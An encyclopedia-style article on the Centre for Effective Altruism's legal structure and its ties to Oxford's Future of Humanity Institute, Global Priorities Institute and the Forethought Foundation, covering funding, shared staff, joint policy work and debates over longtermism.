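# The Centre for Effective Altruism's ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Global Priorities Institute and Forethought Foundation

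## The four organisations and who was legally responsible for each

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), founded in Oxford in 2011, supports the community around effective altruism, a movement and research field whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good and then act on their findings. According to its *What is CEA?* page, CEA runs global conferences, supports hundreds of student and city groups, moderates an online forum, and makes grants through EA Funds. Zach Robinson has led CEA since early 2024.

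Two research institutes at the University of Oxford developed alongside the Centre for Effective Altruism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years, and led it until it closed in April 2024. FHI brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study "big-picture questions for human civilization". A prominent subject was existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

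The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its first director and closed at the end of July 2025. It did global priorities research, the academic study of which problems should get limited resources first, mainly in philosophy and economics. Much of its philosophical work concerned longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its "strong" form, the most important one.

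The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research began inside CEA in 2018 to fund and promote global priorities research beyond Oxford. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of CEA, directed it. The research organisation now called Forethought came later and does different work.

The four organisations belonged to two legal entities. FHI and GPI were parts of the University of Oxford, within its Faculty of Philosophy. CEA and the Forethought Foundation were both part of a single charity, which was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2022 and has been called Effective Ventures since. Outsiders easily took the four for one body because they shared people, donors and, for some years, a building.

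### Why sources give two founding years

Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income to effective charities, began in 2009, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, began in 2011. Their founders wanted both to grow and to pay staff. For legal convenience, they registered one organisation, CEA, over the two instead of registering each.

According to the timeline in its *Our history*, the Centre for Effective Altruism was founded in 2011, and the term "effective altruism" came out of the same process. The first paid staff started in the summer of 2012. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, registered the charity on 20 November 2012, according to the Commission's *Governance Effective Ventures Foundation* page. Writers who give 2012 as the founding year are usually referring to the charity's registration.

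The charity's formal purposes still reflect its origins. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* entry, which reproduces them from the register, lists three specific purposes: making charities more effective and improving giving to them, educating people about the ethics of career choice, and relieving poverty, partly through research. The first two closely match the work of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. None of the three mentions existential risk or the long-term future, so work on those subjects had to come under the broader opening clause, which lets the trustees pursue any purpose that is charitable in English law.

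### The two meanings of "CEA"

For a few years "CEA" meant little more than the umbrella charity. The charity then took on activities of its own: the EA Global conferences from 2015, EA Funds in 2017, a new version of the forum in 2018, and grants to local organisers. Jeff Kaufman (2022), in *CEA Disambiguation*, described the result as a community-focused "CEA" inside the umbrella "CEA". The name referred to the community-focused team when people said that CEA ran EA Global, but to the whole charity when they said that 80,000 Hours was part of CEA.

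Terms like "spin off" were also unreliable guides to legal status. CEA's timeline lists Giving What We Can as merging into CEA in 2016 and spinning off in 2020, but the 2020 change gave it independent leadership and left it in the same charity. It became a separate legal entity only in 2024, as Giving What We Can (2024) announced on 31 August.

In September 2022 the board renamed the charity. The stated reason was to avoid confusion with the organisation of the same name inside it. Effective Ventures announced the change in *CEA Ops is now EV Ops*, a post mainly about the team that handled operations for the various projects. A sister charity in the United States changed its name somewhat later. In early 2023 the boards of Effective Ventures compared the renaming to Google's creation of Alphabet, and conceded that their first announcement had been unclear about both the names and the legal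 structure.

For the year to June 2022, the last before the renaming, the charity reported income of £140.6 million. That figure covers every project within the charity, so it is far larger than the community-building team's budget. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) breaks down spending by project for later years. In the year to June 2024, the charity spent £35.3 million, of which CEA accounted for £8.1 million.

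Grants are ambiguous in the same way. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded all four organisations or their shared offices. In February 2023 it recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operational costs, to go "via Effective Ventures Foundation", the charity formerly called CEA. GPI was a university institute that the charity neither owned nor managed, but in a list sorted by payee, the money would look like support for effective altruism's community builders. Other grants were for the charity itself, including $11,425,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to Effective Ventures as general support.

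The two kinds of grant differ in the purpose attached to the money, which the charity's accounts record. Under charity accounting rules, a gift made for a particular purpose goes into a restricted fund, which the trustees may spend only on that purpose. Effective Ventures kept one such fund for GPI, which held £760,174 at the end of June 2024, and another for FHI, which held £249,403 in mid-2023 and was empty a year later. A reader therefore needs to know the stated purpose of a grant "to CEA" from before the renaming, or "to Effective Ventures" after it, to tell who benefited.

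### Fiscal sponsorship and university employment

CEA, 80,000 Hours, the Forethought Foundation and the others operated under fiscal sponsorship, in which one charity receives money and employs staff for projects that have no legal body of their own. Donors to the Forethought Foundation gave to the charity and named the project. The charity recorded the gift in the project's fund, hired the project's staff, signed its contracts and answered to the regulator. The project's leader decided what work to do, within a budget and the authority the board had delegated.

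Effective Ventures told readers in early 2023 that such projects were not legally separate non-profits, although many people in the community thought they were. The projects had their own names, websites and directors, which made them look separate from outside. Asked who would answer for a serious mistake, the boards replied that a project's leader was responsible for errors of programme or strategy, and new interim chief executives for problems that affected several projects. The boards had final responsibility for everything in their charities. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, there had been no chief executives at that level, and every project leader reported directly to a board.

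Effective Ventures, the charity responsible for the Forethought Foundation, had five members on its UK board in early 2023: MacAskill, Tasha McCauley, Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Beckstead. MacAskill therefore helped supervise a project he directed. His term on the board ended on 21 September 2023, according to Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* filing list. Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy, the charity's largest donor, as does Eli Rose, who joined the board in 2024. Effective Ventures disclosed that Open Philanthropy supplied £7.1 million of the £11.2 million it received in grants and donations in the year to June 2025.

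FHI and GPI staff were employed by the University of Oxford, so appointments, contracts and the acceptance of grants all went through university procedures, and a willing donor was not enough to create a post. By FHI's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is one side's account of a dispute, but whoever was right, the faculty had the legal authority to make those decisions and CEA's trustees had no say in them.

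Effective Ventures could only help FHI and GPI from outside. It classes both as affiliates, meaning organisations with a similar mission that shared its premises and received its advice and, at times, its grants. It does not list either among its sponsored projects. The trustees describe FHI as an affiliate "during the year ending 30 June 2025", but FHI had closed more than two months before that year began. They probably carried the sentence over from an earlier report.

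### CEA's separation from Effective Ventures

Sponsorship had made it easy to start projects, but it also exposed the charity that housed them to legal or financial problems in any one of them, as the aftermath of FTX showed. In November 2023 the UK trustees decided to move every project into an independent body. Robinson, then running the US charity, announced the plan the next month in Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. He argued that the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation much more apparent, and that established projects would do better with structures designed for them. He expected the process to take one to two years.

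In January 2024, CEA confirmed in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that it would leave, set up its own legal entities and bring its operations in-house. Other organisations left before it did: Giving What We Can, then the Centre for the Governance of AI in November 2024, Forethought on 28 February 2025 and 80,000 Hours on 31 March 2025. CEA had planned to leave with EA Funds as a single organisation, but the exit was delayed, so the two merged on 1 July 2025 while still inside Effective Ventures.

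By early 2026 CEA was the last project left in Effective Ventures. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) gave early to mid-2026 as the new target for leaving. A reader asked why CEA should still leave when no other projects remained. CEA replied that it wanted a structure built for a single organisation. For example, it said, Effective Ventures needed two chief executives, one in each country, while the new structure would need one.

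CEA's website now describes that new arrangement, naming three legal bodies: Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., a public charity in the United States, and two UK companies limited by guarantee, Centre for Effective Altruism UK and Centre for Effective Altruism Community UK, both with registered offices at Trajan House in Oxford. The website does not list Effective Ventures among them. It gives no charity number for either UK company and no date for the change, though the target makes 2026 likely. Older pages still circulate, including one where CEA calls itself "an Effective Ventures project", and reference works that repeat this description are out of date.

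The old charity, number 1149828, no longer serves most of its purpose. Its average staff fell from 109 to 68 in the year to June 2025. The trustees do not intend to sponsor anything new and expect to wind it down in 2026 or later.

| Organisation | Dates | Legal home | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | Founded 2011; charity registered November 2012 | The charity itself and a team within it until 2022; then a project of Effective Ventures; now a US charity and two UK companies | Active |
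| Effective Ventures | New name, from 2022, of the charity formerly called CEA | Registered charity in England and Wales, with a separate US sister charity | Trustees expect to wind it down in 2026 or later |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 to 16 April 2024 | University of Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Closed |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 to end of July 2025 | University of Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Closed |
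| Forethought Foundation | Begun 2018 | Project of the CEA charity, later Effective Ventures | No longer a sponsored project; the later research organisation Forethought has been independent since 28 February 2025 |

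## The Future of Humanity Institute: joint policy work, people and ideas

CEA and FHI worked together most closely through the Global Priorities Project, a small policy research team they formed in 2014. The team, which was separate from GPI, tried to work out which of the world's problems deserved attention first and to interest governments and philanthropists in the answers.

New ventures at CEA began in a Special Projects team, which tried several activities before choosing which to expand. In a July 2014 post, *Special Projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, Niel Bowerman, then on CEA's staff, listed the joint project among these activities. He wrote that the team regularly visited government departments and 10 Downing Street to discuss policy proposals. FHI published the team's first policy report, which dealt with unprecedented technological risks. The report's seven authors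 included Bostrom from FHI and MacAskill from CEA.

The project's lead researcher was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician. In March 2014 he described its plans to Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. Grace's *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* reports that he expected to spend a while experimenting, mostly with research but also with some lobbying, and then continue with whatever seemed most valuable. He wanted both to compare particular problems and to improve the methods for comparing them.

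One of Cotton-Barratt's examples was nuclear fusion. People have some idea how good success would be but very little idea how hard it is to achieve, and any research budget depends on a guess about the difficulty. He was writing a paper on how to estimate returns in such cases. He favoured putting numbers on these guesses so that others could dispute them, though he warned that a bad model could be worse than none. He also thought the long-run effects of policies were very important, but he did not want the project to work only on those, because speculative research persuades fewer people and he feared that outsiders would dismiss the project.

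The staffing suggests that the partnership suited both sides because CEA could employ people more cheaply, while FHI brought expertise in catastrophic risk and a place in a university. In 2014 the work occupied the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, some of them on FHI's payroll, and cost roughly one salary plus a share of CEA's rent and administration. A year later the project had two nearly full-time staff and wanted a third. In *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt put the cost of a new employee at £35,000 to £40,000 and said they would recruit in CEA's next hiring round. They said that hiring through the university would cost more but might attract better researchers.

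### How the project ended

CEA counted the project as one of its five teams, so it could reorganise it. It did so in July 2016, when MacAskill became chief executive of what is now Effective Ventures and put four of the five teams under a single management. He said that the separate teams had sometimes run similar activities and that decisions affecting all of them had been slow. The project's policy work went to one new team, and its work on "fundamentals", meaning theoretical research on how to do the most good, went to another. MacAskill left the future of the policy work open because of recent events in British politics. The country had voted to leave the European Union the month before.

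FHI got its share of the project some months later. *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) announced that CEA was moving its policy work on existential and technological risks to FHI, along with Seb Farquhar, who had run the project. CEA had decided to concentrate on the effective altruism community. It continued to sponsor the fundamentals team, which had two full-time researchers and one part-time, and Cotton-Barratt was about to join part-time to lead its research. CEA's timeline dates the whole division of the project to 2016.

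### The report for Finland's foreign ministry

The partnership's best-documented product, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), came out after this reorganisation, still under the old Global Priorities Project name. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs paid for it and hosted its launch at the Finnish embassy in London. Farquhar was the lead author. His five co-authors included Cotton-Barratt, Stefan Schubert of CEA's fundamentals team and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI.

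To collect ideas, the project first brought twenty academics and policymakers from five countries to Oxford for two days in February 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the participants produced more than 140 possible objectives. The three they ranked highest were side events at meetings such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics.

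The team then drew up a list of 107 proposals from that workshop, their own brainstorming and a joint session with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They removed duplicates and proposals that were too vague, too narrow or irrelevant to diplomats. Each team member independently scored the rest on how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do and how many resources they already attracted. The top fifteen went forward, along with two from categories that would otherwise have dropped out. Closer study reduced the seventeen to six and then to three. A proposal for a large increase in research funding was among the six, but the team dropped it after feedback from a workshop.

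The first recommendation was to develop rules for research on solar radiation management, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the stratosphere. Farquhar and his co-authors wanted research to go ahead under agreed rules, and took no position on whether it was time to write rules for actual use. They expected governments to be tempted by the technique once warming became costly, because no other known method would lower temperatures quickly and cheaply. But if a programme suddenly stopped while a thick veil of particles was in place, the suppressed warming would return very fast.

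On pandemics, they found that most existing plans assumed a natural outbreak and a national or regional response. Exercises that did cover deliberate attacks tended to use known diseases such as plague or smallpox. They proposed international exercises built around pathogens engineered to be worse than anything in nature, with health and security officials taking part together. They had some evidence that exercises change policy. After one exposed poor preparation for smallpox, the United States in 2002 bought enough vaccine for every citizen.

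The remaining recommendation was to build international attention to existential risk as a whole. The options included a United Nations resolution, training courses for diplomats and official representatives for future generations. The authors also considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly expose the world to a risk of extinction, but advised against pursuing this for now because it would require amending the statute of the International Criminal Court.

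All three measures rested on an economic argument. A country that reduces a global risk pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote. This argument explains why the authors addressed diplomats, but not why they chose these three measures. For example, they listed artificial intelligence among the leading risks but made no separate recommendation about it. They conceded that another group might well have chosen different measures.

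It is hard to say what the report achieved. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a retrospective by one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, gives the report as an example of policy work but does not connect it with any government decision. CEA's part in the report was also easy to miss. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, credited FHI alone, as did the student newspaper Cherwell in *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017). But FHI's own website named the joint project and CEA.

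### People who worked for both

Toby Ord was involved with both FHI and effective altruism before CEA existed. He published a paper with Bostrom in 2006, and a photograph in Sandberg's retrospective shows him in a discussion with FHI researchers in 2008. He then co-founded Giving What We Can. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes him as a senior researcher at FHI and a key figure in the founding of effective altruism. In early 2015 he was spending a couple of hours a week on the Global Priorities Project. He published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in 2020 while at FHI.

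Bowerman moved from the charity to the university. In early 2014 he was spending a good part of his time on the joint project, but was about to spend less on it so that he could work on outreach for effective altruism. He was FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017.

Cotton-Barratt's roles overlapped more. He attended an FHI seminar in May 2012 and led the joint project's research from 2014. According to the profile *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, he was CEA's Director of Research before he became a research fellow at FHI. From 2018 he led FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute to explore its subjects. He resigned in 2021 and by early 2023 was a trustee of Effective Ventures.

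Farquhar had been on the founding team of 80,000 Hours. The profile *Seb Farquhar* states that he joined CEA "to establish" the Global Priorities Project. By his own account, however, he had been on the team for just under two months in spring 2015, when the project was already a year old. After the 2017 transfer, he managed FHI's external relations. Ben Garfinkel, the part-time researcher on CEA's fundamentals team in February 2017, appears in a photograph of FHI's new AI governance group from the same year.

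### What each side took from the other

Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between FHI and effective altruism. In his account, effective altruists took up existential risk and macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. FHI in turn began to choose topics by counterfactual impact, the difference work makes compared with what would have happened without it.

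Publication dates support the first half of this. Bostrom published a paper analysing existential risks in 2002 and "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, before either FHI or CEA existed. "Astronomical Waste" starts from the premise that value adds up across lives. The resources of space could support an enormous number of good lives, so on this premise every year of delay in settling it loses some value, but extinction would lose all of it. Suppose that the usable future lasts a billion years. Starting a year late then loses about a billionth of its value, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Someone who accepts the premise should therefore put safety well ahead of speed. People who reject it could have several other reasons to care about extinction. Farquhar and his co-authors, who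 cited both of Bostrom's papers, also appealed to one of these, fairness between generations.

The 2017 report traced the concern with extinction to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) as well as to Bostrom. But some of the vocabulary can be followed from FHI to CEA. Bostrom used the term "crucial considerations" for facts or arguments that would radically change which actions seem best, and gave a talk on them in 2014 at Good Done Right, an academic conference that CEA hosted. Two years later MacAskill named them as one of the two main subjects of CEA's fundamentals research.

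The evidence that effective altruism influenced FHI in turn is weaker. In April 2006, three years before Giving What We Can began, Bostrom wrote that FHI concentrated on questions where new insights "would bring the greatest payoff". Sandberg recalls that some of the institute's earliest discussions were about how to set research priorities. By 2016 FHI had made its test more explicit, stating on its website that it pursued questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and open to some useful progress. Effective altruists commonly compare causes by the same three criteria, and the joint project's team used close equivalents to score its 107 proposals that year. So effective altruism probably gave FHI a more precise way to state and apply a principle that it already held. Ord belonged to both groups from the start, which also makes it difficult to say which influenced the other.

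Funding may have mattered as much. In its early years, FHI had to take on less relevant projects because academic funders would pay for them. It could choose topics by impact much more easily once it had donors who did not restrict their gifts to a particular subject.

### Who paid for FHI

CEA was not among FHI's main funders. Sandberg gives these figures for the larger sources:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
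|---|---|---|
| James Martin 21st Century School, Oxford | 2006 to 2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school's Future of Technology programme | 2012 to 2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The European Research Council also awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. The donation behind the 2018 grant was at the time the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, and much of it remained unspent. Sandberg blames this on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and its later hiring freeze. The fund that Effective Ventures held for FHI was small by comparison. CEA and FHI both came to depend on Open Philanthropy as a large donor, but its money gave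 neither of them control over the other.

### The AI governance team

In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on the governance of AI, meaning the rules and institutions that might steer its development. Its researchers studied China's AI capabilities and proposed a "windfall clause" under which companies would widely share extreme profits from AI. The programme grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left the university and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions.

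Sandberg calls the new centre an independent organisation. Its leadership was independent, but legally it became a sponsored project of CEA's charity and remained one until November 2024. It probably moved there directly in 2021, since a team leaving the university needed a new employer, but Sandberg's account of the departure does not mention the charity.

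## The Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation

When CEA divided up the Global Priorities Project in 2016, it was also planning a larger academic venture. In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) announced plans for an "Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism" whose researchers would publish in academic journals. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who had started out in the philosophy of physics, would direct the research. Michelle Hutchinson, who had a doctorate in applied ethics, would stop running Giving What We Can to manage the institute's operations. The institute opened two years later as GPI.

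CEA housed the project at first and paid its first two employees, Hutchinson and Jon Courtney, who spent most of their time applying for grants. CEA's *Fundraising for 2017* reports that they had submitted four applications by the end of 2016. One had failed, one looked likely to succeed, and they had heard nothing about the other two. *CEA's strategic update for February 2017* (2017) reports that the project had by then received a first small grant and that the institute was ready to operate inside the university, independently of CEA.

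Accounts differ on when GPI joined the university. CEA wrote in *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) that it had incubated GPI until the middle of 2017 and that GPI had then done so. But in December 2017 Hutchinson said that the university did not yet recognise GPI as separate from FHI, which officially employed Greaves. Hutchinson later recalled taking the proposal for GPI through about seven university committees. GPI dates its formal establishment to early 2018, so FHI provided its formal base for some months after CEA stopped incubating it.

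### Why the founders wanted a university institute

Hutchinson explained the plan in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world by shaping the ideas*, 2017). Several founders of effective altruism were academics, she said, but they mostly worked on it outside their academic time. Universities reward specialists, so few scholars had studied questions that cut across several fields. She added that some very good researchers would only take a university post, because academics who leave find it hard to return.

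Hutchinson also worried about the movement's reputation. Supporters of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had won press attention before much of the science existed and had been dismissive of researchers in neighbouring fields, who then tried to shut them out. Neoliberal economists, by contrast, had a poor reputation in the 1940s but built up support in universities and dominated economics by the 1970s. These three cases were hand-picked, so they show what the founders hoped for but not how often academic support decides a movement's fate. Hutchinson called GPI the beginnings of "the academic wing of the effective altruism movement".

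Basing GPI at Oxford was expensive. The university required funding for a whole contract in advance, whereas a charity can hire someone and raise the money for later years as it goes along. A permanent post needed an endowment of about £5 million. Indirect charges could add 50–100% of a researcher's salary to the cost, though the university did not always apply them. GPI's place in the Faculty of Philosophy also made it harder to recruit economists, who wanted to belong to the economics department. In 2019 all of GPI's researchers with doctorates were still philosophers.

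Hutchinson also wanted to protect the careers of researchers who joined. Top journals might not accept papers on the institute's subjects, so she planned for them to spend half their time on a shared agenda and half on whatever they liked, including work that would help them get their next job.

The founders dropped "effective altruism" from the name because they wanted to advise governments as well as individuals, and to avoid suggesting that they would study small consumer choices such as whether to buy fair-trade coffee. They also wanted a lasting name with few existing associations. Hutchinson pointed out that a young social movement might rename itself within a few years, and an Oxford institute could not easily change its name to match.

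### Who paid for GPI

GPI never received the large academic grants and relied on philanthropists. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, published in April 2018, credited three donors. Open Philanthropy gave over £2 million, the financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, and the investor Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million. Ding's money secured the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen. By the end of 2019, GPI had received £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from private donors.

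Open Philanthropy's first grant was meant to pay for three early-career researchers, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* (2018). Nick Beckstead, one of the Effective Ventures trustees of 2023, investigated the grant. The money went through Americans for Oxford, which channels American gifts to the university. Later grants took different routes:

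| Date | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with a supplement in August 2019 | £2,410,953 over five years | Americans for Oxford |
| 2020 | $3,298,715 | University of Oxford |
| 2021 | £2,391,333 over four years | University of Oxford |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | Effective Ventures |
| Later in 2023 | £2,395,000 in two grants | Effective Ventures and University of Oxford |

A further grant followed in August 2022. Open Philanthropy gave a single total of £2,395,000 for the last two grants, so the charity's share is unclear. Hutchinson's description of Oxford's rules suggests that a donor might send money for operational costs through a charity because it could hire and spend more flexibly than the university.

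CEA's own contribution was the preparatory work of 2016 and 2017, which included paying two people's salaries. After that it mostly gave practical help. In its *CEA update, December 2017* (2017), for instance, it advertised GPI's vacancies to its supporters and asked them to comment on the institute's research agenda.

### The Forethought Foundation

While GPI was taking shape, *CEA update, October 2017* (MacAskill and Mac Aulay, 2017) announced that Tara Mac Aulay would succeed MacAskill as CEA's chief executive. MacAskill became CEA's president and remained a trustee. He wrote that CEA would develop effective altruism as a community, while he, his two assistants and his colleagues at GPI would develop it as an idea.

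In late 2018 MacAskill and Laura Pomarius, who had worked with FHI's AI governance team, launched the Forethought Foundation to extend that second task beyond Oxford. MacAskill was the director and Pomarius the assistant director. The research fellows were Aron Vallinder in philosophy and Philip Trammell in economics. GPI would do research and host visitors in Oxford, while the foundation would pay for work by scholars at other universities. The foundation was especially interested in whether improving the very long-term future should be altruists' main goal, and it offered to fund both supporters and critics of that idea.

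The Forethought Foundation's main programme was the Global Priorities Fellowship, for master's and doctoral students in philosophy and economics. Fellows received £5,000 a year, could attend an annual meeting in Oxford, and could apply for full funding of their degrees. The foundation also promised to help GPI by improving visitors' stays, saving GPI's staff time and advising on strategy.

The budget for 2019 and 2020 came to between £1.12 million and £1.47 million:

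| Item | Two-year cost |
|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | £300,000 |
| Fellowships, scholarships and small research grants | £650,000 to £1 million |
| Office, travel, software and training | £170,000 |

MacAskill and Pomarius wanted to raise £1.5 million and had £450,000 when they announced the plan. The budget excluded larger research grants, which they intended to recommend directly to wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy gave the foundation £278,488, and smaller donors could contribute through EA Funds, CEA's donation platform.

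They also planned to turn the foundation into an independent UK charity in 2019, but it was still a project of CEA's charity in 2022.

The two bodies' work overlapped. For summer 2020 they set the same application deadline for the fellowship and for GPI's own programme for early-career researchers, which had brought 14 people to Oxford the summer before. By 2024 GPI's director was explaining decisions about the fellowship as the institute's own. Some researchers also worked with both. Vallinder wrote a GPI technical report with MacAskill and the GPI philosopher Teruji Thomas. Trammell became a research affiliate of GPI and published several papers in its series, including one on "patient" philanthropy.

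### The case for strong longtermism

GPI's broad first agenda, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2017), set out three research areas, starting with how to choose between causes. In its first full academic year, the institute settled on longtermism as its main focus and asked every researcher to work on at least one project about it. By the end of 2019 it had published 13 working papers.

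In the best known, "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill argue that in a wide class of decisions, the best option ex ante (given the information available when someone chooses) is one of the fairly few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. A person comparing options can therefore often ignore their shorter-run effects.

The reasoning depends on how many people might live in the future. Suppose one donation would save a thousand people now, and another would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If humanity's survival would mean ten trillion future lives, the second donation saves ten thousand lives in expectation, ten times as many as the first. These figures are invented to show how a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh a large, certain benefit.

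Bostrom had made the same kind of comparison in "Astronomical Waste" fifteen years earlier, and by 2018 it was familiar to effective altruists. In an interview that October, Wiblin and Harris's *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (2018), Greaves said she was trying to make effective altruists' common argument for working on extinction risk "as rigorous and precise as possible". She and MacAskill also tried to make the conclusion depend less on Bostrom's premise that value adds up across lives. They argued that it holds under a range of plausible views about population ethics, how to weigh different people's interests, and decisions under uncertainty. For example, someone who sees no loss in people never being born may still care how well life goes for people who will be born.

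This shows at most which option is best. Many moral theories allow people to do less than the best, for instance by putting their own families first. Greaves and MacAskill therefore added a second step, arguing that when enough is at stake, people ought to choose the best option even on theories that consider more than consequences.

### Dissent inside the institute

Mogensen disputed that second step in a working paper from the same year. He accepted for the sake of argument that the options best for the far future are the best overall, but found strong grounds to deny that high stakes make choosing them a duty. His colleague Christian Tarsney examined a different worry, that if the far future is almost impossible to predict, an action's expected effects on it may be too slight to outweigh short-term considerations.

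Greaves had worked on this kind of ignorance, which philosophers call cluelessness. She thought it harmless in simple cases. Going back to a shop to ask for missing change will alter who is born in later generations, but the effect is as likely to be good as bad, so the possibilities roughly cancel out. They do not cancel when there are systematic reasons to expect an effect in one direction and serious arguments on both sides, as with faster economic growth. A decision may then depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to set.

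David Thorstad, another philosopher at GPI, challenged the arithmetic in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023). People who want to prioritize existential risk often say it is high. Thorstad pointed out that if it stays high, humanity probably has a short future, which leaves less to save.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

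*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. If people removed this century's risk completely but later risks stayed the same, humanity would be certain to survive this century and could expect four more, five in all. The gain is one century's worth of value, which is a great deal but not astronomical, and it would be the same if the risk were 1% or 50%.

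The estimates become astronomical again if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but falls to 0.1% per century afterwards, removing this century's risk gains the equivalent of 200 centuries. Thorstad therefore concluded that the usual case depends on a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, and he doubted the arguments for expecting one. Much of the disagreement is thus about forecasting, because someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values can still reach a far smaller number.

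"Existential Risk and Growth" offers one economic reason to expect such a period. Leopold Aschenbrenner began the paper during a summer fellowship at FHI. Trammell, a Forethought economist, later joined him as co-author, and the paper became a Global Priorities Institute working paper. Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that new technology can create danger, but that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may then rise and later fall as societies spend more on reducing it. If so, faster growth could lower the total chance of catastrophe, even while raising the risk in the short run, because humanity would pass through the dangerous stage sooner. The result depends on reasonably good policy, and bad enough policy can reverse it.

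GPI gave its critics substantial roles. Thorstad, for example, edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, which included the final version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism". But the institute chose the subject, and most of its critics disputed particular steps of an argument that their own colleagues had made prominent.

### The dispute over funding

Greaves stepped down in 2022. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, described her aims in 2023 in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute replaced its joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. The philosophy agenda now had whole sections on advanced AI and on the moral status of animals and digital minds.

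A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how GPI could afford this wider programme. The reader wrote that Open Philanthropy had given GPI about $3 million roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, but had listed no grants since. The reader added that there had been no fellowship that year and that postdoctoral hiring seemed to be on hold.

Vivalt agreed that money was less freely available than before but called the picture misleading. She said that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder, that its grants could cover activities many years ahead, and that the dates on its website did not match when GPI applied for or received money. GPI had paused the fellowship, she said, mainly because it took so much of its researchers' time and because most of the benefit came from the few strongest participants. The new agendas were meant largely for scholars elsewhere,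 who already did most of the work in economics and psychology. The reader apologised and corrected the comment about funding.

By 2019, private donors had given GPI more than Open Philanthropy had, which supports Vivalt's claim. But Open Philanthropy's later grants were large, and she gave no figures for other donors in those years, so it is unclear how much GPI depended on Open Philanthropy by 2024. In the same reply, she announced that she was resigning for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, would be acting director.

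The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing statement. Tighter funding and the loss of a director may both have contributed, but neither GPI nor Vivalt had said they would lead to closure. Over seven years, the institute had held 20 academic workshops, and economists from its training programme for future doctoral students had gone on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

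### Today's Forethought

The organisation now called Forethought shares a name and a founder, MacAskill, with the 2018 foundation. He started the newer organisation with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Dalton was a full-time researcher on CEA's fundamentals team in 2017 and later ran CEA.

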